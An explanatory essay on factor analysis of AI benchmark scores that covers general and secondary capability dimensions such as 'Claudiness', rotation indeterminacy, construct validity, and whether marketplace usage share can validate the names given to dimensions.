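# Can usage data tell us what the hidden capability dimensions of AI models mean?

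## Factor models of AI benchmark scores and the case for checking them against usage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, such as contest math problems or bugs to repair in real software. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) counted 40 language benchmarks in the report on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model and 43 benchmarks in the report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, so researchers use statistical models to replace dozens of scores with a few hidden numbers per AI model. The researchers then choose names for these numbers, such as "general capability" or "reasoning". Checking whether a name is right requires evidence from outside the benchmarks, and records of which models people use are an obvious candidate.

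### Two hidden numbers per model

A score matrix is a table with AI models as rows, benchmarks as columns and scores as entries. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, treats such a table as the end product of every AI evaluation. Real score matrices have many empty cells, where nobody ran the model on that benchmark. Here is a small invented example without gaps. The last two columns and the last two rows hold the hidden values.

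| | Math | Science | Coding | Long documents | First hidden number | Second hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 80 | 57 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 56 | 68 | 1 | −2 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 | −1 | 2 |
| Model D | 25 | 40 | 23 | 49 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 40 | 55 | | |
| First loading | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | | |
| Second loading | 5 | 0 | −3 | −4 | | |

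Each of the sixteen scores equals the benchmark's average, plus the benchmark's first loading times the model's first hidden number, plus the benchmark's second loading times the model's second hidden number. For example, model B's score on long documents is 55 + 5 × 1 + (−4) × (−2) = 68.

Each hidden variable is called a *dimension*, or factor. It is estimated from the score matrix and accounts for scores rising and falling together. A model's *factor score* is its estimated position on a dimension, and a benchmark's *loading* is how strongly its scores depend on that dimension. The first dimension in the table is a *general dimension*, which is the largest one and has nearly all benchmarks loading on it with the same sign. This dimension alone would put model A ahead of model B on everything, but B scores higher on long documents. The *second dimension*, the largest pattern left after the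 general dimension is removed, explains why.

Compression doesn't help with a table this small, since it takes twenty numbers to reproduce sixteen, but it saves a great deal on a large one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, a matrix of 11,172 cells with 23.3% of them filled. Two dimensions for that matrix need 434 factor scores and loadings, plus an average for each benchmark. When they hid known scores and tried to recover them, the error was lowest with two dimensions, and half of their final method's predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. That method comes from recommender systems, where the rows are viewers, the columns are films, and a hidden factor can be compared with a film's *popularity*, the number of users who chose or rated it.

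Real scores never fit the recipe exactly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the standard factor model as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is the list of one model's benchmark scores, $L$ the loadings, $f$ the model's factor scores and $e$ the error. Principal component analysis, the commonest way to compress a score matrix, looks for the few combinations of benchmarks that reproduce as much of the variation as possible, and it has no $e$. Factor analysis keeps the $e$, so that a quirk of one benchmark, such as an odd answer format, need not leak into the estimate of what the benchmarks share. In practice the two often give similar results, according to *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*.

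### Why a dimension has no name

The computation returns unlabeled columns of numbers, and the direction of each dimension is arbitrary. If an analyst flips the signs of all the loadings and factor scores on the second dimension of the invented table, each predicted score stays the same, but a positive factor score now means "leans toward long documents" instead of "leans toward math". The analyst can also turn the axes to new positions that fit equally well (a *rotation*), which changes the benchmarks that load on each dimension.

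The *label* is the name an analyst gives a dimension, usually after looking at which benchmarks and models sit at its two ends. Zeng and Papailiopoulos labeled their first dimension "general capability". They labeled their second "domain lean" because long-context and coding tests sit on one side of it and agentic search and competition math on the other. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzes the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions, and labels one factor "misconception resistance" because it loads most strongly on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" for what remains after the general dimension, a label that refers to Anthropic's Claude models rather than an ability.

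These labels are guesses, and such a guess can look good for a long time before it fails. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine an investigator who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all load on one large factor. The investigator decides that the factor is skill in manipulating words. Low scorers also have trouble expressing their ideas and misread complex directions, which fits the label. But then a puzzle with wooden blocks, explained in pantomime, turns out to load strongly on the same factor. This casts doubt on the label, even though the earlier loadings are still correct.

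One can fill in a missing benchmark score from two unnamed dimensions, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do, but a dimension's name matters once somebody relies on it for a case the score matrix does not contain. A firm that wants a model to prepare tax returns will probably never find a benchmark for its own paperwork, so it infers that a model described as "good at mathematics" will be good at this work too. Software makes similar inferences automatically. *HyDRA* (2026) describes a system that sends each request to one of several models according to capability profiles computed from benchmark results. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a capability number estimated from benchmark scores to correct a price index for quality, and if the number measures something that buyers do not care about, the index is inaccurate. The meaning of benchmark scores also matters to regulators. Kearns points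 to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" and lists benchmarks among the tools for judging that.

### The case for usage

A flaw that many benchmarks share becomes part of the dimension, so reading the loadings more carefully will not show whether a label is right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site. The models that score highest are those that had the site in their training data. Rankings barely change between runs and the benchmark passes every internal consistency check, but it measures memory for particular solutions. Detecting this requires a *criterion*, an outside variable to check the measure against.

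The criterion here is *usage share*, the fraction of tokens, requests or revenue that goes to one model. A token is a short chunk of text, the unit in which developers bill. Anyone citing usage share should specify which fraction they mean. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers, ranks models by tokens in one chart and counts requests in another, and notes that neither measures users or spending.

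In April 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed using the OpenRouter rankings to evaluate models. He was responding to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The paper warns that developers may overfit to one prominent leaderboard without making real progress. Karpathy argued that OpenRouter's customers have real work to do, run their own private evaluations, and have a reason to choose well. Willison (2025) quotes this argument with approval in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

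There are good reasons to check benchmark scores against usage. A customer who picks a bad model pays for the tokens and is left with failed work, whereas someone reading a benchmark score has nothing at stake. Customers also try models on tasks that no developer has seen. A developer can train on questions that resemble a public test, but it's much harder to train for the private tasks of thousands of strangers without making the model better at such tasks. Customers on OpenRouter can also easily act on what they find. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) set a one-factor capability scale beside OpenRouter data. They note that a buyer there changes models by editing one string of text and pays the posted price, and they regard these buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability in the market.

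Usage can also be divided by type, which allows sharper checks. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that no single model dominates across uses and that demand for intelligence varies widely between applications. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, including programming and translation. A dimension labeled "coding" should track a model's share of programming tokens more closely than its share of translation tokens. If it tracks both equally well, the label is flawed, even if both correlations are high.

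Perhaps the best argument is that usage and benchmarks go wrong for different reasons. Leaked test questions distort a benchmark score, but they do nothing for a customer whose software keeps crashing. When two measures with unrelated faults agree, their faults are a poor explanation of the agreement. (This breaks down to the extent that customers pick models by reading benchmark tables.)

The weaknesses of usage as a criterion were visible from the start. Karpathy called a customer's choice a vote for "some combo of capability+cost", so the criterion reflects price as well as ability. Willison worried that one very large customer could move the rankings by switching models. Both are cases of *criterion contamination*, which is influence on the criterion from something other than the attribute it is meant to reflect. Much of it comes from *deployment choices*, which are decisions by a developer,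 platform or government about price, default placement, access or withdrawal.

### Three claims that a check might support

Suppose that models A, B, C and D from the invented table have 30%, 40%, 10% and 20% of the tokens on some marketplace. These shares correlate at 0.71 with the general dimension and at −0.71 with the second. Four models prove nothing, of course, but imagine the same pattern in a hundred. An analyst could be claiming any of the following:

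1. **Prediction.** Factor scores on the dimension predict usage share.
2. **Distinctness.** The dimension is separate from the others, and it predicts something about usage that they do not.
3. **Causation.** The dimension is the ability in its label, and differences in that ability cause the differences in benchmark scores.

Prediction is the easiest to establish, and it doesn't require naming the factor. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something that matters to the employer. Likewise, a cloud provider forecasting demand for a new model doesn't need to know what a factor means if it predicts demand.

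Showing that a dimension is distinct requires more evidence. Kearns illustrates the requirement with two math benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, their scores should rise and fall together, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz, which is *discriminant validity*. Otherwise, there is no evidence for a mathematical ability separate from doing well on benchmarks in general. The second dimension in the invented example seems to meet this requirement because its factor scores are uncorrelated with those on the general dimension, so the general dimension cannot explain the −0.71. Buyers seem to prefer models that are relatively strong on long documents.

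Suppose the four models cost $6, $3, $7 and $4 per million tokens. These prices line up perfectly with the second dimension, so the −0.71 could just as well mean that buyers like cheap models, and no analysis of these four rows can separate the two explanations. The dimension can still be used to predict usage, at least until somebody changes a price, but these data can't support the claim that buyers want the ability.

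Even if every model cost the same, usage might not show whether an ability causes the benchmark scores, because usage plays no part in producing them. A dimension might predict usage because it reflects model size, for example, if larger models both score higher and attract more customers. Kearns suspects something like this of the general dimension in earlier factor studies. A dimension might also measure exactly what its label says and still fail to predict usage. A math dimension could do so because few customers need to win math contests.

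A failed check against usage is hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the attribute, the theory that produced the prediction is wrong, or the study was a poor test of it. Here, the factor's label may be wrong, buyers may not want the ability, or one customer's traffic may have dominated the data.

### Two accounts of validity

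How strongly prediction and distinctness support a causal claim depends on what makes a measure valid. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the attribute it is said to capture. Psychologists have argued about it for seventy years, and two of their positions matter most here.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases where no criterion is fully trustworthy. They held that explaining what an attribute is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect the attribute to observable things, and others connect it to other attributes. Together the laws form what they call a nomological network, and a label gets its meaning from its place in that network. Researchers derive predictions from the network, test them, and revise either the measure or the theory when a prediction fails. Success on very different kinds of prediction counts for more than repeated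 success on one kind. They wrote that the attribute is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

Under this account, usage data can help validate a capability dimension even though the data are flawed. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test, and that researchers can begin with a poor criterion and later outgrow it. People first had reason to trust the thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust it over touch because it proved more regular (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading) and because a theory of heat explained why the mercury expands. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale likewise first gained credibility by agreeing with schoolteachers, whom later testers felt free to overrule. Usage share could provide similar initial evidence for a capability dimension. But trusting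 the thermometer over touch was justified by its relations to many other things, and a dimension that predicts only token shares lacks that support.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this way of defining validity. They consider a test a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. They add that validation research should study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores, not how the attribute relates to other attributes. Applied to AI, this rules out usage as the main evidence, because the relationship between a model's reasoning and its sales doesn't show whether reasoning produces its benchmark answers.

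Suppose a dimension labeled "reasoning" predicted usage share in ten kinds of work, strongly where the work needs reasoning and weakly where it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl would see good grounds for adopting the label, at least for now. Borsboom and colleagues would still ask whether reasoning exists in these models and whether it produces the scores. Their question matters because quite different causal structures can generate identical data. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that two correlated abilities can imply exactly the same correlations among four tests as a single general ability with two specialized ones beneath it.

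Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that factor models of differences between individuals support causal conclusions about those differences, but not about what goes on inside any one individual. Likewise, a factor labelled "reasoning" could explain why model A outscores model B without describing a process inside either one, so even a true causal claim about the factor may mean less than the label suggests.

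Stanford AIMS Lab combines the two accounts in a way that suits the three claims well. It takes its definition of validity from Borsboom and colleagues and its method from the tradition of Cronbach and Meehl, in which researchers gather different kinds of evidence for a causal claim that they cannot confirm directly from the data. Prediction and distinctness are then evidence for causation, but neither can replace it. The direct test would be to raise a model's reasoning ability, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the scores rise, but the Lab concedes that such clean interventions are rare.

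## What factor studies of benchmark scores have found

Nearly every factor study of AI benchmarks has found a large general dimension. The studies differ in how many other dimensions they find and what those dimensions are. This makes it hard to check a dimension's label against usage data, because a dimension that changes with the choice of models or benchmarks has no fixed meaning.

### The first studies

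In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared only 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM test suite. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and together they explained 82% of the variance in scores. One author, a cognitive scientist, had noted which ability each task was supposed to test, and the team used these notes to label the factors comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning.

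Some loadings fit the labels badly. TruthfulQA, which the notes list as a test of knowledge, had the highest loading on the reasoning factor, while two tests of deductive reasoning loaded on it only weakly. The sample was also small and uneven, with 21 of the 29 models coming from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. The conventional fit statistics were poor, although a second, Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way. Still, a single ability would not easily explain why models tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modeling factor (−0.50).

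Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed far more models and settled on one factor. The data were scores on 22 tests for 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The first factor explained 85% of the variance. *Parallel analysis*, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the matching factor in random data, supported keeping two. Ilić rejected the second because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and TruthfulQA was the only test that depended mainly on it.

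The published version has different data and a more complicated result. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and 12 tests, and expected to find a general ability with four narrower ones beneath it, taken from a theory of human intelligence. That model failed because some of the estimated variances were negative. Parallel analysis now suggested one dimension, but neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fit the data well. They settled on a general factor with 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. "One dominant factor" is a fair summary, but the smaller factor depends on a series of fixes to the model that another team might have made differently.

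A newer study of the same kind, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), uses data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

### Larger matrices and question-level data

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, the source of the "Claudiness" label, starts from the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks. Burnham kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, filled in missing scores, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component explains about half the variance. Its twelve largest weights are all positive, from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single kind of test dominates it. Under parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest looked like noise.

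Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two arguments for exactly two dimensions. The first is that two dimensions predict withheld scores best. To test whether this came from copying the scores of near-identical models, they removed the 17 newest models from the matrix and predicted each one's withheld scores from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two dimensions still did best when they converted percentages to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, but one, two and three dimensions did about equally well on the raw percentages.

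Their other argument is that two dimensions always explain more than 90% of the variance in the parts of the matrix with no missing scores. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because those parts are tiny. One has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two dimensions were bound to explain much of the variance.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions rather than benchmark totals, using six benchmarks and more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeatedly sampled questions, fitted six candidate structures to each sample, and tested how well each structure predicted held-back answers. Their main measure is the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. One general factor reached 0.90, and adding a separate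 factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Letting the separate factors correlate with each other slightly improved the fit to the sample but lowered the score on held-back answers to 0.77, a typical sign of overfitting.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the structure with a general factor and six separate ones, seven dimensions in all. But each separate factor belongs to one benchmark, so it may reflect that benchmark's format or scoring as much as any ability. A structure with six unrelated factors and no general one also predicted held-back answers at 0.95, although it fit the correlations between questions worst of all.

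*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, found two dimensions of a different sort. It analyzes the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that test reasoning and ten from a safety suite. The method had no information about which benchmarks were which, yet it returned one dimension that Ai2 labels general reasoning and another that it labels safety. One exception is BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, which correlates at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and hardly at all with the safety dimension. BBQ also loaded on reasoning in the study by Burnell and colleagues, which used different models and a different method, so this is one of the few detailed findings that have held up across studies.

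| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 3, correlated |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 tests | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| Burnham | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks since 2023 | 1, second borderline |
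| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 benchmarks | 2 |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | questions from 6 benchmarks | 1 general, 6 benchmark-specific |
| Ai2 | 100 | questions from 16 benchmarks | 2 |

### Are "Claudiness" and "domain lean" the same dimension?

Burnham first read the second component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" In agentic tasks, a model takes many steps with tools, such as operating a computer. A colleague then said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham thinks both readings are right, since Anthropic has focused on agentic coding and seems to be making Claude this way on purpose.

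Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their second dimension a domain lean. Four of their top five models are also Claude models, but that isn't enough to show that the two analyses found the same thing. The table below compares the two analyses, matched at the end where the Claude models fall.

| | Burnham | Zeng and Papailiopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks at the Claude end | The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld, Factorio Learning Environment | MRCR v1, BigCodeBench, RepoQA, MBPP+, AA Intelligence Index |
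| Benchmarks at the other end | VideoMME, VPCT, FrontierMath Tier 4 | xbench-DeepSearch, HMMT Feb 2026, BrowseComp-ZH, CyberGym, AIME 2026 |
| Models at the Claude end | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (two versions), Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4, 3.5 Sonnet |
| Models at the other end | GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (two versions), o4-mini | GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Ministral 8B |

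The two analyses partly agree. Three Claude models appear in both lists, and hard mathematics is at the opposite end from Claude in both. But the two lists of benchmarks don't overlap, and agentic tasks are at different ends. Burnham's are mostly office work and computer use, and they are at the same end as Claude. In the other analysis, the agentic tasks at the extremes are web search and computer security, and they are at the opposite end from Claude. Both patterns could hold if operating a computer and searching the web are separate skills, but then "agentic" is a poor word for either dimension.

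The other ends look even less alike. Burnham's consists of OpenAI models, including GPT-5, one of the strongest in the data. Four of the five models at the far end of the domain lean are small. Llama 3.2 1B seems out of place at the same end as competition mathematics, but missing scores may explain this. It came out in September 2024, well before the 2026 contests at that end, so its position probably depends heavily on extrapolation.

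The dimension might also partly separate older tests from newer ones. BigCodeBench, RepoQA and MBPP+ are from 2024 or earlier, while two of the five benchmarks at the opposite end are 2026 contests. The Claude models at the top came out between October 2024 and August 2025, and none of the six later Claude models in the matrix made the top five. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also mention that their second dimension may reflect task preparation, meaning how much a model trained on the kind of task a benchmark measures.

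Two of their other experiments bear on the labels, though neither was designed to test them. When they hid all models from the same developer, predictions for a model did not get significantly worse, which counts a little against "it's Claude". The difference was close to significant, with p = 0.011 on one measure of error and a threshold of 0.01. Hiding all benchmarks from the same category made no detectable difference either. This doesn't rule out a dimension about domains, because even with the other math benchmarks hidden, a model's math score could be predicted from its scores on benchmarks at the opposite end of the dimension.

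The direct test of whether the two dimensions are the same would be to correlate the factor scores of the models that appear in both analyses. This is easy to do because both groups have released their data. The dimensions probably overlap at the Claude end, but there is no good evidence yet that they are the same. If the second dimension predicts a model's share of programming tokens, programmers may want the skills at one end of it, or they may like Claude for some other reason. An analyst who isn't sure what the dimension is can't tell which explanation is right.

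### Why the number of dimensions varies

Some of the disagreement comes from different rules for counting dimensions. Parallel analysis counts those that are larger than chance would produce, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose the number that best predicts hidden scores. Each extra dimension in their matrix adds 217 numbers to estimate from 2,604 scores, so including a real but small third ability could make predictions worse. Their count of two also depends on what counts as a dimension, because their final method stores each model's average as well as its two factor scores.

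The number of factors also depends on the researchers' judgment. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* settles on three because that structure stayed stable and interpretable when the researchers split the data at random. Its "misconception resistance" label comes from the TruthfulQA test, which also defined the second factor that Ilić discarded as unlikely to replicate. Both studies used Open LLM Leaderboard data, so Ilić may have been wrong to drop that factor. Maimon and colleagues report eight factors.

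The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models are included, and it can even change sign. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) report that MATH and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, correlate at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size. In their explanation, large models beat small ones on both tests, which hides a trade-off that shows up in the subset. An analyst would find one ability in the full set but two opposing ones in the subset.

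A leaderboard sample with thousands of rows may also contain far fewer independent cases, because many entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out. They found that information about who submitted a model accounts for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture does.

**Missing scores.** Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix had 188 models and 316 benchmarks before filtering, with 7.6% of its cells filled. They kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8 models, which roughly tripled the share of filled cells. The remaining gaps are far from random, because well-known models have scores on well-known benchmarks and developers tend to report newer models on different benchmarks from older ones. The standard mathematical guarantees for filling in a matrix assume that the missing cells are a random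 sample, so they don't apply here. Popular models also have more benchmark scores, so their factor scores are better estimates, and popularity has already influenced the dimension before anyone compares it with usage.

The way analysts fill in missing scores can also affect the dimensions they find. Zeng and Papailiopoulos labeled their dimensions from a matrix they had completed with a two-dimensional model, and such a matrix cannot reveal a third dimension. They did check the general dimension against the original scores alone, and 131 of 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it. Burnham filled in each missing score with a weighted average over the five nearest neighbors. If a Claude model's nearest neighbors are mostly other Claude models, this method fills in its missing scores mostly from theirs, which could make Claudiness look stronger than it is.

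**Benchmark totals or single questions.** Sha and Zhao measure dimensions with a formula that needs no cutoff. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance on dimension $i$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If one dimension holds all the variance, the result is 1. Two equal dimensions give 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.2. The six benchmark scores of the second Open LLM Leaderboard give 1.7.

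A benchmark can seem to have more or fewer dimensions depending on whether the data are total scores or results on single questions. In a benchmark of function calling (having a model operate other software), the second dimension accounts for 26% of the variance in category scores but 5% in single questions. Sha and Zhao conclude that totals can exaggerate the number of dimensions, and suspect that this affects Kearns's study. But their own results show that totals can also reduce the number. MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, has an effective 1.1 dimensions when they use its 14 subject scores and 6.8 when they use its questions. Averaging over many questions cancels out whatever is peculiar to each one, which question-level data keep. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also inflates the count, by a factor of about two. In a coding benchmark with an effective 29 dimensions, only eight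 or nine were larger than in shuffled data.

The choice of benchmarks may matter most. Ai2's safety dimension appeared in a set where ten of the sixteen benchmarks were safety tests, and it is unlikely to appear in a matrix of math and coding tests. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

### Two explanations of the general dimension

The general dimension appears under nearly all of these choices, but this doesn't show what it is. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one separately. They improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

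A little algebra shows why a factor model has trouble telling these worlds apart. Suppose a model's skill in area $k$ is

$$s_k = b_k t + u_k$$

where $t$ is common to all areas, $b_k$ is how strongly area $k$ depends on it, and $u_k$ is particular to the area. In the deep world, $t$ is the underlying ability. In the contingent world, it is how much the developer invested overall. If the $u_k$ are unrelated to $t$ and to each other, the covariance between areas $j$ and $k$ is $b_j b_k \mathrm{Var}(t)$ in both worlds. Factor analysis works from these covariances, so it returns the same general dimension either way.

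High correlations between very different tests are weaker evidence for the deep world than they seem. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, so the subject of a test matters surprisingly little. But a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, and Epoch AI notes that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations.

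Looking at shorter periods should reduce this effect. Krakauer (2026) did this with four benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models specialized for reasoning. We would expect such a drop if developers had started to invest unevenly in separate abilities. However, the first period contains only eight models and the second only four, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

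Kearns controls for a different common cause, model size, using a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. On Open LLM Leaderboard results, this fit better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. This is good evidence that size accounts for much of the general dimension among open models, but it doesn't show whether larger models are better at everything because of one deep ability or many separate ones. The approach is also hard to extend to the leading commercial models because it requires each model's size, and only 25 of the 84 models collected by Zeng and Papailiopoulos have a published size.

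Burnham counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic invested in agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Burnham considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though even that spending might produce skills that carry over widely. A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still tracked the general dimension, the deep world would look more likely. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

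The general dimension should correlate with usage share in both the deep world and the contingent world, so we could not use that correlation to tell them apart either. In the deep world, customers would choose the more able models. In the contingent world, developers improve many skills together because customers demand them, and customers would again choose the models that have more of those skills.

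## What one outside variable can identify in a factor model

Even if researchers agreed on how many dimensions a score matrix has and the usage data were perfect, a correlation between usage share and a dimension would not show that the dimension's label is right. The analyst could have chosen different axes that fit the benchmark scores exactly as well and found a different correlation.

### Two explanations of the same scores

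The invented table describes models A to D with a general dimension and a second dimension that contrasts math with coding and long documents. We can mix these into two new dimensions, P and Q. A model's factor score on P is 0.8 times its first factor score plus 0.6 times its second. Its factor score on Q is 0.6 times its first minus 0.8 times its second. The same formulas give the new loadings.

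| | Math loading | Science loading | Coding loading | Long-document loading | Factor scores of A, B, C, D | Correlation with token share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0.71 |
| Second | 5 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 1, −2, 2, −1 | −0.71 |
| P | 11 | 8 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2, −0.4, 0.4, −2.2 | 0.14 |
| Q | 2 | 6 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 0.4, 2.2, −2.2, −0.4 | 0.99 |

Model B's score on long documents is now 55 + 1.6 × (−0.4) + 6.2 × 2.2, which is 68 as before. The other fifteen scores are also unchanged. But the two versions suggest different interpretations of the models. In the original, one general ability accounts for 87% of the variance, and there is a trade-off between math and long documents. With P and Q, there is no trade-off, and the variance is split more evenly. P, which is mostly math, accounts for 60% of it, and Q, which is mostly coding, accounts for 40%.

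This works for any factor model. In the notation $x = Lf + e$, take any invertible matrix $T$ and insert it next to its inverse:

$$x = Lf + e = (LT)(T^{-1}f) + e$$

The new loadings are $LT$ and the new factor scores are $T^{-1}f$. Their product and the error are unchanged, so both versions fit the benchmark scores equally well. Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*, count $k^2$ constraints needed to remove this freedom from a model with $k$ dimensions. Requiring the dimensions to be uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 each, supplies $k(k+1)/2$ of them and leaves $k(k-1)/2$ free angles, one for every pair of dimensions. A model therefore has one free angle if it has two dimensions, and 28 if it has eight.

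Analysts choose the angles by convention. Principal component analysis puts the first axis where the scores vary most and each later axis where most of the remaining variation lies. Applied to the invented table, it returns the original version. *Varimax*, a popular rotation rule, turns the axes until each dimension has a few large loadings and many small ones. In this example, it turns them by about 40 degrees, which brings them close to P and Q. Both rules give a definite answer, but neither uses information about what the benchmarks measure. The principal components also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Adding a second coding test that behaved just like the first would turn the axes, even though the models hadn't changed.

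In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, with labels such as "Precision & fidelity" and "Social & ethical judgment". They write that the loadings are identifiable only up to rotation, that they treat the skills as uncorrelated by convention, and that rotations like varimax make the loadings sparser and easier to interpret. If each real ability affects only a few tasks, the sparse version is probably close to the truth. But that assumption fits badly with a general ability that affects nearly every benchmark.

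### What a regression on usage finds

Now suppose a larger study has two uncorrelated dimensions, both standardized to a variance of 1. Usage share correlates at 0.6 with the first and 0.3 with the second. Because the dimensions are uncorrelated, these are also the coefficients in a regression of standardized usage share on the factor scores, and the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.45$$

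If the analyst turns the axes by an angle $\theta$, the correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ become

$$r_1' = r_1\cos\theta + r_2\sin\theta, \qquad r_2' = r_2\cos\theta - r_1\sin\theta$$

| Turn | Correlation with first dimension | Correlation with second dimension | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 26.6° | 0.67 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 45° | 0.64 | −0.21 | 0.45 |

An analyst could draw three different conclusions from the same models, customers and benchmark scores, depending on the choice of axes. With the original axes, the analyst would report that usage supports both dimensions. With the axes turned 26.6 degrees, the analyst would report that buyers care about the first dimension and are indifferent to the second. At 45 degrees, buyers seem to avoid the second.

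The models can be pictured as points on a sheet of paper, with the regression as an arrow pointing toward those with higher usage. Rotating the axes turns the grid lines but leaves the points and the arrow in place. An analyst can therefore choose an angle that gives the first dimension any correlation with usage from −0.67 to 0.67. The invented table shows the same problem more starkly. Buyers want general ability and dislike a lean toward math on the original axes, but on P and Q they want Q and hardly care about P.

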